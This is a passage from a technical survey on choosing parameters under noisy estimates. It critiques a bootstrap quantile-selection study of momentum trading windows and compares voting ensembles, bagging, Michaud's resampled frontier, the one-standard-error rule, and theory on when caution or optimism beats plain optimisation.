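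The 50% level would choose nearly the same windows as plain optimisation, and have an in-sample ratio close to 0.6, unless short blocks broke up the patterns in the prices or the program followed the printed algorithm. The reported ratios at most levels are 0.1 to 0.2, so one of these probably happened.

In either case, the chosen window may have been little better than one picked at random. A random window also has a modest in-sample score and a small gap, because it wasn't chosen for a high score that may have come from luck. Oliveira and colleagues did not compare their method with a random window or with the twelve-month window that earlier research had recommended. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the resampling did more than steer the trader away from the window with the highest in-sample score.

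The two additional benchmarks, called classical bootstraps, are weak comparisons. As described, they take the highest score across all resamples and windows, for each asset or for the whole portfolio. This favours lucky resamples as well as lucky windows, so a large gap between them and quantile selection is almost guaranteed. Even so, both beat plain optimisation on the funds' test data.

### Drawdowns over a shorter period

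For maximum drawdown, plain optimisation chose windows with training drawdowns of about 15% on the funds and 20% on futures. The bootstrap levels chose windows with training drawdowns of around 30%. In the test period, every method had a drawdown between 18% and 22% on both datasets.

The choice of method therefore made almost no difference to the result. Oliveira and colleagues describe the bootstrap as leading to pleasant surprises, since its drawdowns improved from 30% in training to about 20% in testing. But the test period was only a quarter as long, and shorter periods have shallower drawdowns anyway. For a strategy with no average profit, the expected maximum drawdown grows with the square root of the length, so the shorter period alone would reduce a 30% drawdown to about 15%.

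Profitable strategies show the same effect less strongly. Landolfi simulated returns with a given true Sharpe ratio and recorded the median maximum drawdown. For a strategy with 10% annual volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the median was 9.0% over one year and 17.8% over five. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, it rose only from 6.0% to 9.6%. *Maximum Drawdown* (Magdon-Ismail and Atiya, 2004) proposed scaling laws that let investors compare drawdown-based measures for funds with records of different length. Applying such a correction before calculating the gap would have made the result much less surprising.

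The same correction shows that plain optimisation did overfit. A window with a 15% drawdown over the training period should have had roughly 7% or 8% over the test period if its small drawdown had been more than luck, but it had about 20%. A trader who used the training figure to decide how much money to risk would have been badly misled.

The reported drawdown gap does not match these levels. Oliveira and colleagues report a gap of nearly 20 percentage points for plain optimisation on both datasets. The average gap over a set of assets must equal the difference between the average training and test drawdowns, but that difference is 3 to 7 points on the funds and at most 2 points in either direction on futures. Either the gap or one of the drawdown levels must be wrong.

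### Correlated assets and levels chosen afterwards

Oliveira and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread of results across assets and treated the assets as independent, although they are not. Nine of the 21 funds each hold shares in a single American industry, and these industries mostly rise and fall together. The list of futures also includes the two-year and ten-year US Treasury notes twice each, under different codes.

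A component shared by all the results moves them together, so it doesn't show up in the spread between them. If the results have an average correlation of 0.1, an interval calculated from that spread is too narrow by a factor of about 1.8 for 21 funds and about 2.6 for 50 futures. At a correlation of 0.3, the factor for 21 funds is 3.2.

This is less of a problem for comparisons between methods, because the common component affects every method and partly cancels. But the right test for such a comparison uses the difference between two methods on each asset, and Oliveira and colleagues checked whether separate intervals overlap. Their claims of statistical significance also concern the Sharpe gap, and the test scores matter more. On futures, the interval for the Sharpe gap under plain optimisation overlapped with the interval for the 50% level, which is in the middle of the range they recommend.

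That range comes from the test results, so the recommended levels will probably do somewhat worse on new data. The evidence is also inconsistent across scores. For maximum drawdown, the text favours the lowest levels over the middle ones.

*Quantile-Based Skewness for Fuzzy Numbers With Probabilistic Foundations* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results. It proposes a different quantile-based way to choose portfolios, with two settings to tune. The best combination of settings had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.361, compared with 0.279 and 0.324 for two benchmarks. The paper notes that this combination was picked after inspecting the whole grid of results, and that differences of this size are within sampling error for 32 months of data. It leaves to future work a test that fixes the settings in advance, or chooses them on a validation period and then evaluates them once.

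### A test that could settle the matter

A better experiment would fix the quantile level, block length and ranking rule before anyone looked at the test data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which assesses trading strategies found by language models, follows this principle. In the period used for the search, it corrects for the number of strategies tried. It then checks what survived on a separate period, using a block bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio and a paired test to compare the strategy's daily returns with those from buying and holding.

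For the momentum rule, the main comparison should be the difference in test scores between bootstrap quantile selection and plain optimisation on the same assets. Resampling whole dates for all assets together would preserve their correlations, so the confidence interval would no longer be calculated as if the 21 related funds were independent. Comparisons with random windows and a fixed twelve-month window would show whether the bootstrap picks better parameters or only avoids the luckiest ones. For portfolios, the equivalent benchmarks are classical optimisation at several levels of risk aversion and ellipsoids of several sizes, with the same trading costs for every method.

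Real prices alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence. Suppose two portfolios have returns with a correlation of 0.8 and true Sharpe ratios that differ by 0.2. A test at 5% significance would need about 78 years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more than 300 years if the difference were 0.1. Walk-forward testing on many markets would help, but only to the extent that the markets are independent.

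Simulated markets avoid this limit because the researcher knows the true performance of every candidate and can calculate the regret directly. *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* offers a way to keep such simulations close to real data. Its procedure resamples returns, trading volumes and economic data in blocks averaging 300 trading days, using the same dates for every series. It then rebuilds the price histories and signals, re-estimates the models and reruns every strategy from the start. Blocks that long preserve much of the momentum that a twelve-month window relies on. The original record serves as the truth in the simulated market, so a researcher could count how often a cautious quantile picks a better window than plain optimisation, and measure how much it gains or loses when the two disagree.

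## Choosing by voting or averaging across resamples

Bootstrap quantile selection scores every candidate on every resample and compares the scores. Other methods repeat the whole optimisation on each resample and combine the winners by a vote or an average. The older one-standard-error rule estimates how noisy the scores are, then picks the simplest candidate whose score is close to the best.

### Voting on small subsamples

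Qian, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Subsampled Ensemble Can Improve Generalization Tail Exponentially*, proposed two voting methods. Both work with any algorithm that turns data into a choice, including plain optimisation, and run it on subsamples much smaller than the dataset. Majority Vote Ensembling (MoVE) is for a finite list of candidates:

1. Draw $B$ subsamples of $k$ observations each, without replacement.
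2. Run the algorithm on each subsample and note which candidate it picks.
3. Return the candidate it picked most often.

With continuous parameters, such as portfolio weights, every subsample gives a slightly different answer, so no answer gets more than one vote. Retrieval and ε-Optimality Vote Ensembling (ROVE) avoids this with a second round:

1. Draw $B_1$ subsamples of $k_1$ observations, run the algorithm on each, and list all the solutions.
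2. Draw $B_2$ new subsamples of $k_2$ observations and calculate the cost of every listed solution on each.
3. On each new subsample, give a vote to every solution whose cost is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest.
4. Return the solution with the most votes.

One subsample can vote for several solutions, so nearly equal good solutions don't split the vote. Qian and colleagues set $\epsilon$ so that the leading solution gets a vote from about half the subsamples.

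### One observation against the vote

Their example is a linear programme with one variable. The decision maker picks $\theta$ between 0 and 1 to minimise the average of $z\theta$, where $z$ is a random unit cost with a mean of 1 and a symmetric distribution. The best choice is $\theta = 0$, but plain optimisation gives 0 only when the sample average of $z$ is positive, and 1 when it is negative.

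A single observation can make the average negative. By symmetry, the first $n-1$ observations add up to at most $n-1$ half of the time. If the last one is then below $1-n$, the total is negative. The two events are independent, so

$$\Pr(\hat\theta = 1) \ge \tfrac12 \Pr(z < 1-n).$$

The right side shrinks slowly when $z$ is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. If the chance of a value below $1-n$ falls in proportion to $1/n^2$, doubling the data only divides this bound by four.

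Suppose 99 of 100 observations lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, and the other is −150. The sample average is −0.51, so plain optimisation picks 1. Only 10% of subsamples of ten contain the −150, so the other 90% vote for 0. The majority would switch to 1 only if at least seven of the 100 observations were −150.

The vote needs small subsamples here. A full-size bootstrap resample contains the bad observation 63% of the time, so a vote across such resamples would pick 1. Choosing by a low quantile of resampled performance does pick 0, but only because that choice always scores zero. If we reverse every sign, the best choice becomes 1, which the vote picks, but the 25% quantile rule still picks 0.

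### When the vote is reliable

Qian and colleagues prove a bound for a finite list of candidates and independent observations. Call a candidate bad if its true cost exceeds the lowest by more than a chosen tolerance. On a fresh sample of $k$ observations, the algorithm must pick its most frequent choice more often than it picks all the bad candidates together. If so, MoVE returns a bad candidate with probability at most

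$$|\Theta|\left[4e^{-c_1 n/k} + e^{-c_2 B}\right],$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of candidates and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are larger when the condition holds by a wider margin. With $k$ fixed and enough subsamples, doubling the data squares the exponential term, for instance from 1% to 0.01%. The linear programme meets the condition at every subsample size, because a symmetric $z$ with a mean of 1 has a positive average more than half of the time.

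Other problems meet the condition only with larger subsamples. In one of the paper's resource allocation problems, subsamples of two observations gave the best results. In another, the best candidate became the most frequent winner only when subsamples had at least five observations, so voting with subsamples of two did badly.

Noisy candidates can cause this problem. Suppose one candidate always scores 0.05, and four others have independent, normally distributed scores with mean zero and standard deviation one per observation. In subsamples of ten, the steady candidate has the highest mean 10% of the time and each noisy one about 22%, so MoVE picks a noisy one. With 2,000 observations, plain optimisation would pick the steady candidate 95% of the time. Quantile selection at a low level penalises noisy candidates, but a vote on small subsamples can favour them. ROVE's tolerance helps, since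 the steady candidate's mean is seldom far below the highest, but in this example it only raises the steady candidate's share of the vote to roughly that of each noisy one.

For a finite list of candidates, Qian and colleagues recommend drawing 200 subsamples, each with ten or $n/200$ observations, whichever is larger. In the example with the noisy candidates, each subsample would have ten observations. For continuous problems, they recommend subsamples of half the data in the first round and $n/200$ observations in the second, with a minimum of 30 in both rounds.

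The recommended subsample sizes weaken the guarantee. The exponential rate requires $n/k$ to keep growing, but with these sizes it never exceeds 200 for a finite list, or 2 in the first round for continuous problems. More data then help only by making the choice on each subsample more reliable. The exponential guarantee for ROVE also covers only a version that uses separate halves of the data for the two rounds. The unsplit version did better in the experiments and is the recommended one, but it is proved only to have a failure probability that goes to zero, and only for a finite list.

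### Results with heavy and light tails

The first experiments trained neural networks to predict an outcome from 50 inputs, with 200 simulated datasets per setting and a test set of one million observations. The heavy-tailed noise was the difference of two Pareto variables with shape 2.1. A lower shape makes extreme values more common, and below 2 the variance is infinite. With this noise, both versions of ROVE had a significantly lower average error than a single network at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for deeper networks. With normal noise and four hidden layers, ROVE's average error was about the same as a single network's, but very bad results were rarer.

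On six real datasets, ROVE made very bad results rarer on three and left them about as common on the other three. The version that splits the data did worse than a single network, probably because each round had only half the data.

Voting also reduced the average cost significantly in four of five optimisation problems with heavy-tailed data, including choosing a portfolio of ten assets. The exception was a linear programme with several optimal solutions, where MoVE did slightly worse than plain optimisation in small samples because the good solutions split the vote. ROVE still did better there.

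The gain was also smaller in a supply-chain problem where the costs of different solutions were strongly correlated, because an extreme observation then hardly affects their ranking. An extreme observation also hardly affects the ranking of neighbouring lookback windows. The theorem doesn't cover momentum rules, since it assumes independent observations and a score that is an average over them.

### Averaging the solutions

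The statistician Leo Breiman introduced *bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating, in 1996. The analyst fits a model on each resample and averages the models' predictions. The more models the combined model contains, the longer it takes to make a prediction. The newer methods MoVE and ROVE instead return a single model from the original family.

Averaging reduces the variance of predictions that change a lot from sample to sample. Qian and colleagues compared bagging, which averages, with ROVE, which votes, on the same subsamples. Bagging had the lower average error for noise with tail shape 2.1, but ROVE did better as the tails got heavier, down to shape 1.1. A vote can discard models that an extreme observation has distorted, which an average would include.

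Bagging stabilises predictions, but not necessarily the choices based on them. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, use a stability guarantee for bagging that applies to any fitting method and any dataset. For example, if a two-class classifier is averaged over subsamples of half of 1,000 observations, at most about 5% of the observations can shift the averaged probabilities by 0.1 or more when removed one at a time. But if the two classes are nearly tied, even a tiny shift can change which one ranks first. Soloff and colleagues therefore return every class close to the top.

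Averaging the resampled Sharpe ratios of two nearly tied lookback windows does not settle which one to use. A trader could avoid the choice by dividing the money among the windows that perform best on different resamples, which amounts to bagging the positions.

### Michaud's resampled frontier

Richard and Robert Michaud patented a method that averages portfolios. It starts from the *efficient frontier*, the set of portfolios with the highest estimated return at each level of risk. Frahm (2014), in *A Theoretical Foundation of Portfolio Resampling*, gives the steps:

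1. Estimate the average returns and covariances from the observed history.
2. Simulate a history of the same length from a normal distribution with those estimates, and estimate everything again.
3. Calculate 101 portfolios along the new frontier, from the lowest risk to the highest return.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 frontiers, and average the weights of the portfolios with the same position on each.
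5. Choose the averaged portfolio with the best return less a penalty for variance, using the original estimates.

Averaging changes the portfolio only if something makes the weights respond unevenly to estimation errors, such as a ban on short positions. Suppose the formula for the best portfolio puts 120% in shares, with a standard error of 50 points, and the investor may hold between 0% and 100%. Plain optimisation gives 100%. The simulated histories give answers spread around 120%, but the limit reduces every answer above 100% to 100%, so the average is about 89%. Without limits, and with known covariances, the average would be 120%, the same as without resampling.

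Frahm explains why averaging can help. If an investor's weights vary from sample to sample but are unrelated to later returns, the variation adds risk without adding expected return, so a risk-averse investor would do better to hold the average of those portfolios. At the extreme, a manager who is equally likely to buy or sell each asset has an average position of zero, and the clients would be better off if the manager stopped trading.

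The average in this argument is over all the histories that could have happened. Resampling averages over resampled versions of the one history that did happen, so it keeps the chance patterns in that history and can add bias. It improves the expected result only if it reduces variance by more than it increases bias.

The argument also fails for an investor whose changes in weights predict returns, because averaging removes the useful changes along with the noise. Momentum rules depend on such changes. Frahm cites a 2001 study by Fletcher and Hillier, in which resampling often worsened strategies that forecast returns from current conditions. It slightly improved strategies that made no such forecasts, although the overall improvement over traditional optimisation was not statistically significant.

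### The Markowitz–Usmen contest and the rematch

In 2003 Harry Markowitz, who had introduced mean-variance optimisation half a century earlier, tested the resampled frontier with Nilufer Usmen in *Resampled Frontiers vs Diffuse Bayes*. They made up ten sets of true returns and risks for eight asset classes and simulated 100 histories from each. A "Michaud player" applied the resampled frontier to ordinary estimates from each history. A "Bayes player" combined each history with a diffuse prior, which adds almost no information, and optimised once. They scored each portfolio by the utility it would deliver under the true returns and risks.

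The Michaud player won on average, which surprised Markowitz and Usmen. *Resampled Efficiency™ vs. Bayes* (Michaud and Michaud, 2004) reports that it won all ten tests for each of three portfolios, by an average of 0.57 percentage points. The Michauds sell the method, so they have an interest in the result.

Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008), in *Bayes vs. Resampling*, repeated the contest and reported sharply different results. They argued that the Bayes player's original algorithm gave only a rough approximation, and replaced it with a more standard one. Frahm describes the rematch as a win for Bayes, but the Michauds call it roughly a tie.

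Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen*, replied that the rematch had put resampling at a disadvantage. It matched portfolios across frontiers by risk aversion instead of by position on the frontier, and they say matching by risk aversion needs many more simulations. It also used only 500 simulations for resampling, against 25,000 for the Bayesian estimates. Both sides therefore attribute the other's result partly to poor computation.

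Harvey and colleagues also proposed a second game, which the Bayes player always won. It scored portfolios by next-period returns drawn from the *predictive distribution*, the distribution of future returns implied by the prior and the observed history. In *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation* (2009), they argue that this is the right comparison for an ordinary investor. The Michauds object that it ignores the true returns, and the objection is sound for this purpose. The Bayes player chooses the portfolio with the highest expected utility under the predictive distribution, so no other player can beat it when the game uses the same distribution to score portfolios.

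The diffuse prior also limits what we can learn about Bayesian methods from either contest. The Michauds point out that the predictive distribution has almost the same average returns as the observed history, with somewhat larger covariances. The Bayes player was therefore close to a plain optimiser with a little extra caution, and hardly shrank the lucky estimates. Frahm reports that a method that does shrink estimated returns beat resampling in a 2006 simulation by Scherer, though the Michauds report the opposite from their own simulation.

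Later work did not settle the dispute. Becker, Gürtler and Hibbeln (2015), in *Markowitz versus Michaud*, found that ordinary optimisation beat resampling on average, but that the choice of estimator and limits on the weights mattered considerably more. Michaud, Michaud and Esch (2017), in *Reply to “Reply to ‘Comment on “Markowitz versus Michaud”’*, said the study had computed their method wrongly. The most plausible reading of the literature is Frahm's, that resampling usually improves on an optimiser that treats its estimates as exact but doesn't systematically beat shrinkage or other methods that allow for estimation error.

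### Preferring the simplest of the near-best

The *one-standard-error rule* picks the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. Breiman and colleagues proposed it in 1984 for choosing the size of decision trees. With $K$ folds, the standard error is the standard deviation of the fold errors divided by $\sqrt K$. If the best model's errors on five folds are 0.90, 1.10, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.00, the average is 1.00 and the standard error is about 0.035, so the rule picks the simplest model with an error of 1.035 or less.

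The formula treats the folds as independent, but their training sets overlap. *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection* (2021) reports simulations in which the estimated standard error was 50–100% too high or too low in some settings. The paper also shows that the formula is justified in large samples if the fitted model approaches the truth quickly enough, as simple models with few parameters do.

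The rule also uses the noise in one model's error, when it should use the noise in the difference between two models' errors. If two errors have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.45 times as large. A simpler model that the rule only just accepts is then worse than the best model by about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, which is unlikely to be luck.

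*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) illustrates this in nuclear physics, where the task is to decide how many resonances, or peaks, to include in a model of how neutrons interact with a nucleus. The original rule chose far too few. A version based on the differences between models came very close to the true number, especially at low energies.

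Whether the rule helps depends on the aim. In the 2021 simulations, it usually identified the relevant variables better than the lowest-error rule when only a few mattered, but it often predicted worse. *The L-test* (2025), which develops a significance test for regression, compared the two rules for choosing the penalty inside the test, and the lowest-error rule worked noticeably better in every setting.

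A version for causal forests, which estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people, has better support. These forests can use the same data to build the trees and estimate the effects, or separate data for each, which restrains the fit more. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) chooses separate data unless its estimated error exceeds the alternative's by more than one standard error of the difference. The results changed little when the threshold varied.

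The rule needs an order from simple to complex, which lookback windows don't have. A trader could treat the twelve-month window from earlier research as the default and depart from it only for a clearly better one. *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't need such an order. It scores each setting by its cross-validation error plus a penalty for how much the fitted model changes when a fold is left out, and sets the penalty's weight by nested cross-validation.

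| Method | What it resamples | What it aggregates | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile selection | The full dataset, in blocks for time series | Each candidate's scores, by a quantile | A noisy score wins by luck |
| MoVE | Small subsamples | Winning candidates, by majority vote | A few extreme observations decide the choice |
| ROVE | Subsamples, in two rounds | Votes for every near-best solution | The same, with continuous parameters or near-ties |
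| Bagging | The full dataset, or subsamples of about half | Predictions, by averaging | Predictions vary too much between samples |
| Michaud's frontier | Histories simulated from the estimates | Portfolio weights, by averaging | Estimation errors produce extreme weights |
| One-standard-error rule | Cross-validation folds | Fold errors, by their average and standard error | A needlessly complex model wins by luck |

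## When a cautious choice beats the plain optimum

Every method described so far departs from plain optimisation to try to get a better result on new data. There is little theoretical reason to expect an improvement when the problem is smooth, data are plentiful and there are few parameters. An improvement is more likely when data are scarce or unevenly spread over the candidates, but the decision maker often needs to know in which direction to move away from the plain optimum, and it may not be possible to learn this from the same data.

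### Lam's theorem

Lam considers a family of methods with an adjustable amount of caution $c$, such as the weight of a penalty or the size of an uncertainty set. At $c = 0$ the method is plain optimisation. With many observations, the chosen setting misses the true optimum by approximately

$$\hat\theta_c - \theta^* \approx e + cK,$$

where $e$ is sampling error, whose size shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, and $K$ is the direction in which caution pushes the choice. Working with a loss, and with $H$ again for its matrix of second derivatives, the regret is

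$$\text{regret} \approx \underbrace{\tfrac12 e^\top H e}_{\text{plain regret}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12 c^2 K^\top H K}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{c\,K^\top H e}_{\text{extra variability}}.$$

The bias term is never negative. The last term averages zero even among samples with the same plain regret, because $e$ and $-e$ are equally likely in large samples. Caution therefore makes regret larger on average and more variable. Lam concludes that plain optimisation is at least as good for anyone who wants less regret and dislikes variation in it, a relation called second-order stochastic dominance.

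The effect depends on how fast $c$ shrinks as data accumulate. If it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the cautious method eventually performs the same as plain optimisation. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias dominates and the cautious method does much worse. If it shrinks at exactly $1/\sqrt n$, the cautious method's average regret stays higher than that of plain optimisation by a fixed proportion.

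The theorem assumes independent observations, a smooth loss, sampling errors with finite variance, and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grow. The cautious method must also respond smoothly to the data and approach plain optimisation as $c$ goes to zero. Lam shows that penalties, uncertainty sets centred on the observed data, and Bayesian versions of these methods meet both conditions. Limits on the parameters don't change the conclusion if the cautious solution reaches the same limits as the true optimum.

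Bootstrap quantile selection with a fixed level has exactly the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, because it deducts a fixed multiple of the standard error. For a trader choosing how much of one asset with known volatility to hold, long or short, plain optimisation sets the position in proportion to the estimated average return. Selection at the 25% level first moves that estimate 0.67 standard errors towards zero, and holds nothing if the estimate was closer to zero than that. If the true return is many standard errors from zero, the average regret is $1 + 0.67^2$, or about 1.45, times that of plain optimisation at the 25% level, and 2.6 times at the 10% level.

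With less data the comparison can reverse. The next table is for an asset with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.4.

| Years of data | Average regret at the 25% level, relative to plain optimisation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 9 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.07 |
| 25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.45 |

The cautious choice does better for roughly the first 13 years. During that time the true ratio is less than about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so the ideal position is small compared with the errors in estimating it, and moving the estimated position towards zero usually helps. After that, caution leaves the trader holding too little of a good asset.

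### Few data and many parameters

Statisticians have long known that shrinking estimates can reduce error, which seems to contradict the theorem. Suppose a shop plans its stock of $p$ products, and the cost of a plan is the sum of the squared distances between each product's planned quantity and its true average demand. Plain optimisation sets each quantity to the product's average demand over $n$ past days. The alternative is to shrink all these averages towards guesses the shop made before seeing the data.

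Let $s^2$ be the variance of daily demand and $\tau^2$ the typical squared error of the guesses. If the shop uses the James–Stein estimator, which works out from the data how far to move, and if the errors of the guesses are normally distributed, its average regret relative to plain optimisation is

$$1 - \frac{p-2}{p}\cdot\frac{s^2/n}{s^2/n+\tau^2}.$$

The second fraction is the share of the variation in the averages that is noise. The first is the price of estimating that share, which is high when there are few products to estimate it from. With $s^2 = 10\tau^2$, the relative regret is:

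| Products | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Lam's theorem applies towards the right of this table. For any fixed number of products, the saving is proportional to $1/n^2$ and the regret to $1/n$, so the saving becomes negligible relative to the regret as $n$ grows. This need not happen if the number of parameters grows with the data. If there are as many parameters as observations, and the total squared error in the guesses is $s^2$, shrinkage roughly halves the regret however many of each there are.

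In the simplest version of the example, with one product and the ideal amount of shrinkage, shrinkage reduces both average regret and its variance. At 100 days, the average falls by 9% and the variance by 18%. Lam's further argument, that shrinkage makes regret more variable and that this cancels the small gain in the average, therefore doesn't hold in this case. The result is still consistent with the theorem, which requires only that the gain be small.

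Shrinkage towards a guess also differs from caution about noisy scores. In the stock example, if demand is symmetric, the standard error of the past cost is lowest at about the average that plain optimisation picks. Selecting by a low quantile would therefore barely change the choice and would miss the saving. Shrinkage helps here because it uses outside information, the guesses, and estimates from all the products how good those guesses are.

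Lam lists other exceptions:

- In some inventory problems, a method called operational statistics does better than plain optimisation at every sample size, whatever the true demand parameters.
- When only a few of many inputs matter, a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero can help a great deal.
- When the loss has kinks, regret may shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$, and in certain examples a penalty on the variance of the loss restores the faster $1/n$ rate.
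- When someone has many small problems to solve at once, pooling them allows the same kind of shrinkage as in the stock example.

### Cautious or optimistic

In *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) studied the range between very small samples and Lam's limit. SAA stands for sample average approximation, which is plain optimisation. Their worst-case method reweights the past observations to make each decision look as bad as possible, with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. Their best-case method reweights them to make each decision look as good as possible. A single number $\delta$ covers both methods, with positive values for caution, negative values for optimism and zero for plain optimisation.

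For small $\delta$, the expected reward on new data is approximately

$$\text{reward}(\delta) \approx \text{reward}(0) + \frac{\rho\,\delta}{2n} - b\,\delta^2,$$

where $b$ is positive. Moving away from zero in either direction biases the decision, which costs $b\delta^2$. But it also changes how much the decision varies from sample to sample, and how sharply the reward falls when the decision is wrong. The number $\rho$ measures the combined effect of these two changes. If the reward is quadratic, the sharpness is constant and only the variation counts, so caution helps if it makes the decision more stable and optimism helps if caution makes it less stable.

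Unless $\rho$ is zero, some value of $\delta$ beats plain optimisation. The best value is $\rho/(4bn)$, and the gain is $\rho^2/(16bn^2)$. This is consistent with Lam's theorem, because the gain shrinks faster than the regret as $n$ grows. Gotoh and colleagues describe the improvement as modest at best.

The formula also implies that, in a smooth problem, the quantile level should move towards 50% as data accumulate, because the best amount of caution falls as $1/n$ while the caution from a fixed level falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. If 25% were right for one sample size, about 37% would be right for a sample four times as large.

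In their example, a shop buys an item for 9, sells it for 10 and can't return unsold stock. Demand is above 250 nine times in ten, by 10 units on average, and otherwise below 250 by 60 units on average. Over 5,000 simulated datasets of 30 observations, no amount of caution beat plain optimisation, which earned 189 on average. The best optimistic setting earned 193, but the true gain must be smaller than 4, since a shop that knew the demand distribution would order 250 and earn about 191.

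Optimism helps here because of the shape of demand. The shop's margin is so thin that it should order an amount that demand exceeds 90% of the time, but the data give little information about the low end of demand. Plain optimisation therefore sometimes leads it to order far too little. A slightly larger order falls just above 250, where observations are dense and the estimate is stable. The reward has a kink, so the example doesn't strictly meet the formula's assumptions.

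Gotoh and colleagues measure how quickly the expected reward would fall if the true distribution were somewhat worse than the observed one, and find that this sensitivity is proportional to the variance of the reward. Near $\delta = 0$, caution lowers the variance in proportion to $\delta$ but lowers the in-sample reward only in proportion to $\delta^2$. A little caution therefore reduces the sensitivity with little loss of in-sample reward, even where it doesn't raise the average reward on new data. Optimism raises the variance at the same rate, which makes the expected reward more sensitive.

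The sign of $\delta$ also has to be estimated from the data. Gotoh and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate the best $\delta$ in 500 simulated datasets. With 15 observations it found the right sign 49% of the time, no better than chance. With 30 observations it was right 88% of the time, but according to the formula the potential gain is then only about a quarter as large as with 15.

Two later simulations show gains from caution in small samples, but neither resolves this difficulty. *Scenario-based Regularization* (2025) drew 200 samples of 50 observations and compared plain optimisation with a version that adds a penalty. The penalised version did better on new data, but the paper used the true cost to choose the penalty's strength separately for each sample. This shows that a good strength exists, but finding it from 50 observations is much harder.

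In a retailer's ordering problem, *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) compared plain optimisation with two cautious methods, averaging 50 trials at each sample size. The more cautious method uses summary measures of demand instead of its full observed distribution. It earned the most in small samples, but the other methods overtook it as data accumulated. Lam expects this of methods that use only partial information, because they may not approach the true optimum even with unlimited data. The milder method, which allows for distributions close to the observed one, beat plain optimisation at every sample size tested. Lam's theorem allows this, as long as the advantage shrinks relative to the regret as the sample grows.

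### Options with unequal records

Choosing from a short list is a different problem, since no smooth curve connects the options. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, consider $N$ options, where option $i$ has $n_i$ past observations, and rules that pick the option with the highest value of

$$\hat V_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives a lower confidence bound, as low quantile levels do. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives plain optimisation, and a positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule that favours options with little data. If every option has the same number of observations, all values of $\alpha$ select the same option.

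Xiao and colleagues first compare the rules by their worst case, meaning each rule's largest average regret over all problems with the given numbers of observations. For every moderate $\alpha$, whether negative, zero or positive, this is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln(N/\eta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of observations and $\eta$ is a small probability of error. No rule can do better than about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, so pessimism has no advantage by this standard. The least-observed option sets the limit because it could be the best or the worst, and no rule can determine which.

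The rules behave very differently in particular problems, as the strategies with true Sharpe ratios of 0.50 and 0.30 can illustrate when one has a twenty-year record and the other a two-year record.

| Rule | Picks the worse strategy if the better one has the long record | Picks the worse strategy if the better one has the short record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% level (pessimistic) | 13% | 71% |
| 50% level (plain) | 39% | 39% |
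| 90% level (optimistic) | 71% | 13% |

If both cases are equally likely, the pessimistic and optimistic rules are each wrong 42% of the time, and plain optimisation is wrong 39% of the time. Pessimism helps only if the trader has reason to think that better strategies have longer records. That is often plausible, because people tend to keep using what works.

Xiao and colleagues make the same point with two groups of options, one good and one bad, where some options were tried many times in the past and the others hardly at all. If the well-tried options include a good one and no bad ones, a pessimistic rule picks a good option, while an optimistic rule picks a barely tried bad one. If the well-tried options are exactly the bad ones, the optimistic rule picks a good option and the pessimistic rule picks a bad one.

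The condition for pessimism to succeed is easier to meet when there are many options, because pessimism needs plenty of data on only one good option, while optimism needs it on all the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues show that if five of ten options, chosen at random, have plenty of data, pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism with probability at least 99.6%. With two options, the figure is 50%.

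The three rules were also compared in simulations, because a better guarantee doesn't ensure a better result. With two options, pessimism and optimism each did best in half of the problems. As the number of options grew, pessimism quickly became the best rule in nearly all problems. In further tests with 100 options, pessimism did best when the best or tenth-best option had 30% of the data. Optimism did best when past decisions had almost never tried the best options and had tried the others equally often.

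They also prove that no rule is close to the best in every problem. For any rule that does well in one problem, there is another where it does arbitrarily worse than a rule suited to that problem. Any argument for pessimism must therefore say which problems matter most. Suppose each estimate lies within a margin $b_i$ of the true value, and the pessimistic rule picks the option $\hat\theta$ with the highest $\hat V_i - b_i$. Then

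$$V(\theta^*) - V(\hat\theta) \;\le\; V(\theta^*) - \big[\hat V(\hat\theta)-b_{\hat\theta}\big] \;\le\; V(\theta^*) - \big[\hat V(\theta^*)-b_{\theta^*}\big] \;\le\; 2\,b_{\theta^*}.$$

The first and last steps use the margins, and the middle one holds because the rule selected $\hat\theta$ over $\theta^*$. The regret is therefore at most $2b_{\theta^*}$, twice the margin on the best option, however noisy the others are. For plain optimisation, the same argument gives a bound of $b_{\theta^*} + b_{\hat\theta}$, which can be large if the selected option is poorly measured.

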